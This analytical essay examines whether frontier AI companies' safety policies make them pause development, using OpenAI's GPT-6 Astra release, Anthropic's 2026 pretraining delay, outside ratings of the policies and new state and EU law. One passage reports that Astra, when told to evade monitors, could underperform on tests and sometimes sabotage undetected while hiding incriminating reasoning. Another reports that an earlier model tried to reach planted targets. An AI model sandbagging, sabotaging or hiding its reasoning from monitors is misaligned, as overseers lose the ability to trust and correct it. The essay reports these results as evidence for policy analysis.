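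Strong evidence supported the rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In an expert-led assessment, it created a web page that took control of a computer when opened in a well-protected browser. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

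OpenAI also had evidence that its safeguards had improved. In tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then used the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, and added tempting targets to the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra tried in none.

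OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version could do defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, but that OpenAI had blocked it from creating exploits for the time being. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions, which OpenAI planned to extend to approved security professionals.

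However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra's behaviour was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. But monitoring the model's reasoning was one of the safeguards OpenAI had added in August so that work on Astra could continue safely.

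A company with a stated risk tolerance would have had to estimate how much danger this added and compare the total with its limit. Under OpenAI's framework, the test is instead whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of senior staff makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. The release may well have been sound, but outsiders have no published figure they could use to check.

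### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to his explanation, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company had "recently decided" that the next generation needed better alignment and security than were then in place, and wanted at least six more weeks to improve them. He said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay.

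He announced other steps too. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that existing models stayed on sale and that more than 100 technical employees were moving from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It calls this wait an experiment.

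Amodei attributed the delay to a standard that Anthropic had newly set itself, rather than to a requirement of the RSP, and described the company's actions as "voluntary and unilateral". Anthropic had announced earlier that month that it had met the RSP's threshold for automated research, but the policy compels a delay after such a finding only in certain competitive situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that he did not think Anthropic had one.

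When the delay ends also depends on his judgement. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". He published no test for deciding whether that progress is satisfactory.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Both assessments could be right, since a delay can set a company back against its rivals without giving the world much more time to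 prepare.

The 14-day wait might achieve more if Anthropic kept it up. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought Amodei was offering only a small slowdown in AI development, which he compared to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90.

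Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after their stock market debut. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, though share prices are a poor measure of what a company gives up for safety.

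### Good preparation or flexible rules

A supporter of RSPs can argue that the stops were so short because the policies had made companies think about safeguards before they needed them, which left little to wait for. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 fit this account well. So does OpenAI's work on biology in 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the High threshold. With Astra, OpenAI had a definition of the danger and a procedure for judging it, and it announced new controls within a day of its finding.

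A critic can point to the timing of the rule changes. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first had to comply. It withdrew its general commitment to pause two weeks after reporting that it could barely rule out the research threshold. Eleven days after Astra came up against the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. That rewrite may make the rules stricter, and companies learn most about a rule when they first have to apply it. But a policy cannot reliably make a company pause if the company changes it whenever a model approaches its limits.

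The preparation argument is strongest for Anthropic's safeguards against misuse in 2025 and much weaker for Astra. OpenAI had almost sixteen months after its 2025 edition to specify a Critical standard. Before the Hugging Face incident, it also did not monitor every training and test run in which models used tools. It hurriedly built much of the protection that Astra needed after an accident showed what was missing.

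None of the six cases severely tested a policy, which would require a model whose safeguards were many months away and a company with a rival close behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges from Anthropic's wider record that it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. In all six cases, the company itself decided what to do, including when to resume.

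| Episode | Condition | What stopped | How long | What ended it | Did the policy require a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out weapons threshold | Nothing | – | – | No; it required safeguards, which were ready |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Research threshold hard to rule out | Nothing | – | – | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Strong hacking ability; no RSP threshold | General release | No end date set | Wider access to await better safeguards | No |
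| OpenAI, after the Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | Accident; no threshold finding | Reinforcement learning on latest models | Two weeks | Tighter controls | Not cited as the reason |
| Astra, August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical hacking ability; confirmed 1 September | Internal work below the new security standard; release | Varied by workload; release came after 27 days | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | Yes; a strict reading required a full halt |
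| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | New internal standard | Pretraining; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; release open-ended | Leaders' judgement in January; better misuse filters | Not cited as the reason |

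## How outside assessors have judged the policies

Most outside assessors score the policies by comparing their text with what a careful company would write. Campos's own organisation, SaferAI, has done this in the most detail.

### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. According to Chow (2024), Campos said the ratings were meant to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk. SaferAI reported in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every company was still far from "strong" risk management, which began above four on the five-point scale used at the time.

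Later that month Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called it weaker and vaguer than the first. He argued that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with general descriptions of what it wanted to detect and achieve, and was in effect asking the public to trust it. He had a point, since nobody can show that a company has missed a requirement it never clearly defined.

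SaferAI has since switched to percentage scores. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its policy never mentions it and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

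Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a good deal by using practices that already exist. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still contained the general commitment to pause.

Campos is one of the study's six authors, and the criteria come from a risk management framework that he and his colleagues had proposed, so the scores reflect his standard as much as they test his prediction. Policies without a numerical risk tolerance were bound to score badly, and all of them did. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. SaferAI also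 disclosed that it had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its policy, which came third.

The criterion closest to the prediction asks whether a company has a clear policy of putting development on hold until its safeguards are good enough. No company scored more than 50%, and only four scored that much:

- **OpenAI** promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.
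- **Anthropic** promised to pause training but was vaguer about models it had already released.
- **Meta** promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. A rival's equally dangerous model could release it from the promise.
- **xAI** wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system.

It is hard to see why xAI's "may" deserved the same mark as Anthropic's commitment. The companies had been clearer about how they would decide whether to go ahead than about when they would have to stop. They did better on the related criterion for decision procedures, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%.

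### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the written policies. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

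The index is only partly independent of Campos. For safety frameworks, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though the institute's own panel did the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk.

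The table compares the two sets of results for the five companies that both assessors covered and that have published policies.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, policy on halting | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | C | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 50% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or less | C | C |
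| xAI | 16% | 50% | F | D |

The reviewers thought too few of the companies' thresholds had numbers, which left outsiders unable to tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of its policy. It also could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

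One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both loosened their own commitments by April 2025, ten months before Anthropic published version 3.0. Despite the criticism, the panel gave Anthropic the best grade for its framework. A promise to stop is a small part of what these grades measure, so a company can drop it and still get the best grade.

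Academics without ties to SaferAI have proposed grading schemes more often than they have used them. Alaga and colleagues (2024) suggested grading the policies from A to F on seven criteria, and Titus (2024) suggested nine criteria, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that neither paper applied its scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies without scoring them. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI scored the two companies almost equally. AI Lab Watch assessed companies' safety practices in general, while SaferAI assessed only the commitments in their policies, where Meta was stronger.

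### Two verdicts on version 3.0

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued most fully that Anthropic damaged trust when it dropped the general commitment to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on 1 April 2026, he thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but argued that these had been promises, that people had relied on them, and that agreements between companies and governments would now be harder to reach.

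His best evidence is earlier statements by Anthropic employees. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some employees had said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers, a protection that version 3.0 of the policy no longer requires.

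Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He also reported that a prediction market on whether the policy would ever force Anthropic to pause, which grew out of the 2023 debate, stood at about 0%. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and the pause significantly hurt the company.

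Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, also viewed version 3.0 negatively at first but became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that could not finish its safeguards in time. It could pause and fall behind. It could formally keep the promise but invoke the competitor exception, which would tempt it to argue that it added little risk even when it added a lot. Or it could openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks, which they thought best. They especially valued the new Risk Reports because no other leading company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

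The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to expensive safeguards or a pause. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Jonas Schuett's similar argument about voluntary policies in general, that the high cost of pausing gives developers strong incentives for superficial compliance. This may be the most serious objection to pause commitments that companies enforce themselves, because a company's finding that it does not need to pause is harder to trust when a pause would cost it more.

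Williams and Freund are closer to Campos on the prediction itself than their favourable conclusion suggests. The loss of the commitment troubled them less than it did others, partly because they "already thought it was unlikely Anthropic would actually pause". They still expected its removal to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, because a company that broke a public promise would have faced scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They thought a Risk Report that called the danger unacceptable and then justified going ahead would provoke much less reaction. They also noted that Anthropic had deleted its language about keeping risks "below acceptable levels", the closest the old policy came to a risk tolerance.

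### From reading policies to watching companies

A score can show that a policy lacks something, which anyone can check against the text, but it is a poor guide to what the company will do under pressure. Anthropic earned the joint highest mark for its policy on halting, then removed the general commitment to halt in its next version. The AI Safety Index criticised OpenAI in July 2026 for weakening its pledge, and the next month OpenAI stopped some of its work on Astra because of its policy.

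xAI is a worse case. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recounts, the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results. The model's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft policy, and when the final version appeared in August, those thresholds had gone. SaferAI's researchers accept that without independent audits, outsiders cannot tell a company with good habits and a thin policy from one with the reverse. The Future of Life Institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

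Outside reviewers with access to confidential material could make better assessments. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provided for an independent review of a Risk Report. According to GovAI, this applied only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the public version. The reviewer's task included checking whether the redactions changed the conclusions. Anthropic later let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request reviews as well, but the company still mostly set its own goals and judged its own progress.

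Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR now had access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to what they publish but cannot veto a report. Other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

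These arrangements address a weakness in external testing. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that such testing finished only "after some period of broad internal use", by which time a dangerous model could already have done harm inside the company. Assessors who work there every day might notice the danger earlier. Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Unlike a bank regulator, METR has no legal power over the companies it assesses, and it helped invent the policies it now checks. It can tell the public that a company should have paused, which outsiders could not do before, but the company can continue anyway.

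### What the law requires

Campos's comparison with aviation and nuclear power points to a different remedy, in which an outside party requires companies to manage their risks. Three sets of rules now impose some requirements of this kind, but only the European Union's includes a duty to stop.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most powerful models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. According to METR (2025), this must include a high-level description of the company's current and planned methods for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The company must also set out in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It may continue to develop, release or use a model only if the risk is acceptable by that standard. Otherwise it must first reduce the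 risk, and if necessary withhold or withdraw the model.

This resembles the procedure Campos wanted, in that the criteria come before the model. But the company writes the criteria, and the Code does not require the company to state a yearly probability of harm. Meta declined to sign the Code. The Act itself gives the European Commission firmer power over every provider. The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a company that refuses. That power covers models on the European market and would not by itself halt a training run.

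California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, which must also cover their internal use of models. They can be fined up to $1 million for a violation. The law contains no condition under which a company must stop. If a company's framework promises a pause, the state could in principle fine it for continuing, although SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a law makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, so breaking a promise in its RSP might not break the law.

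New York came close to a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as passed by the state legislature in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer can comply by publishing a framework, following it and reporting incidents, even if the framework would never make it pause.
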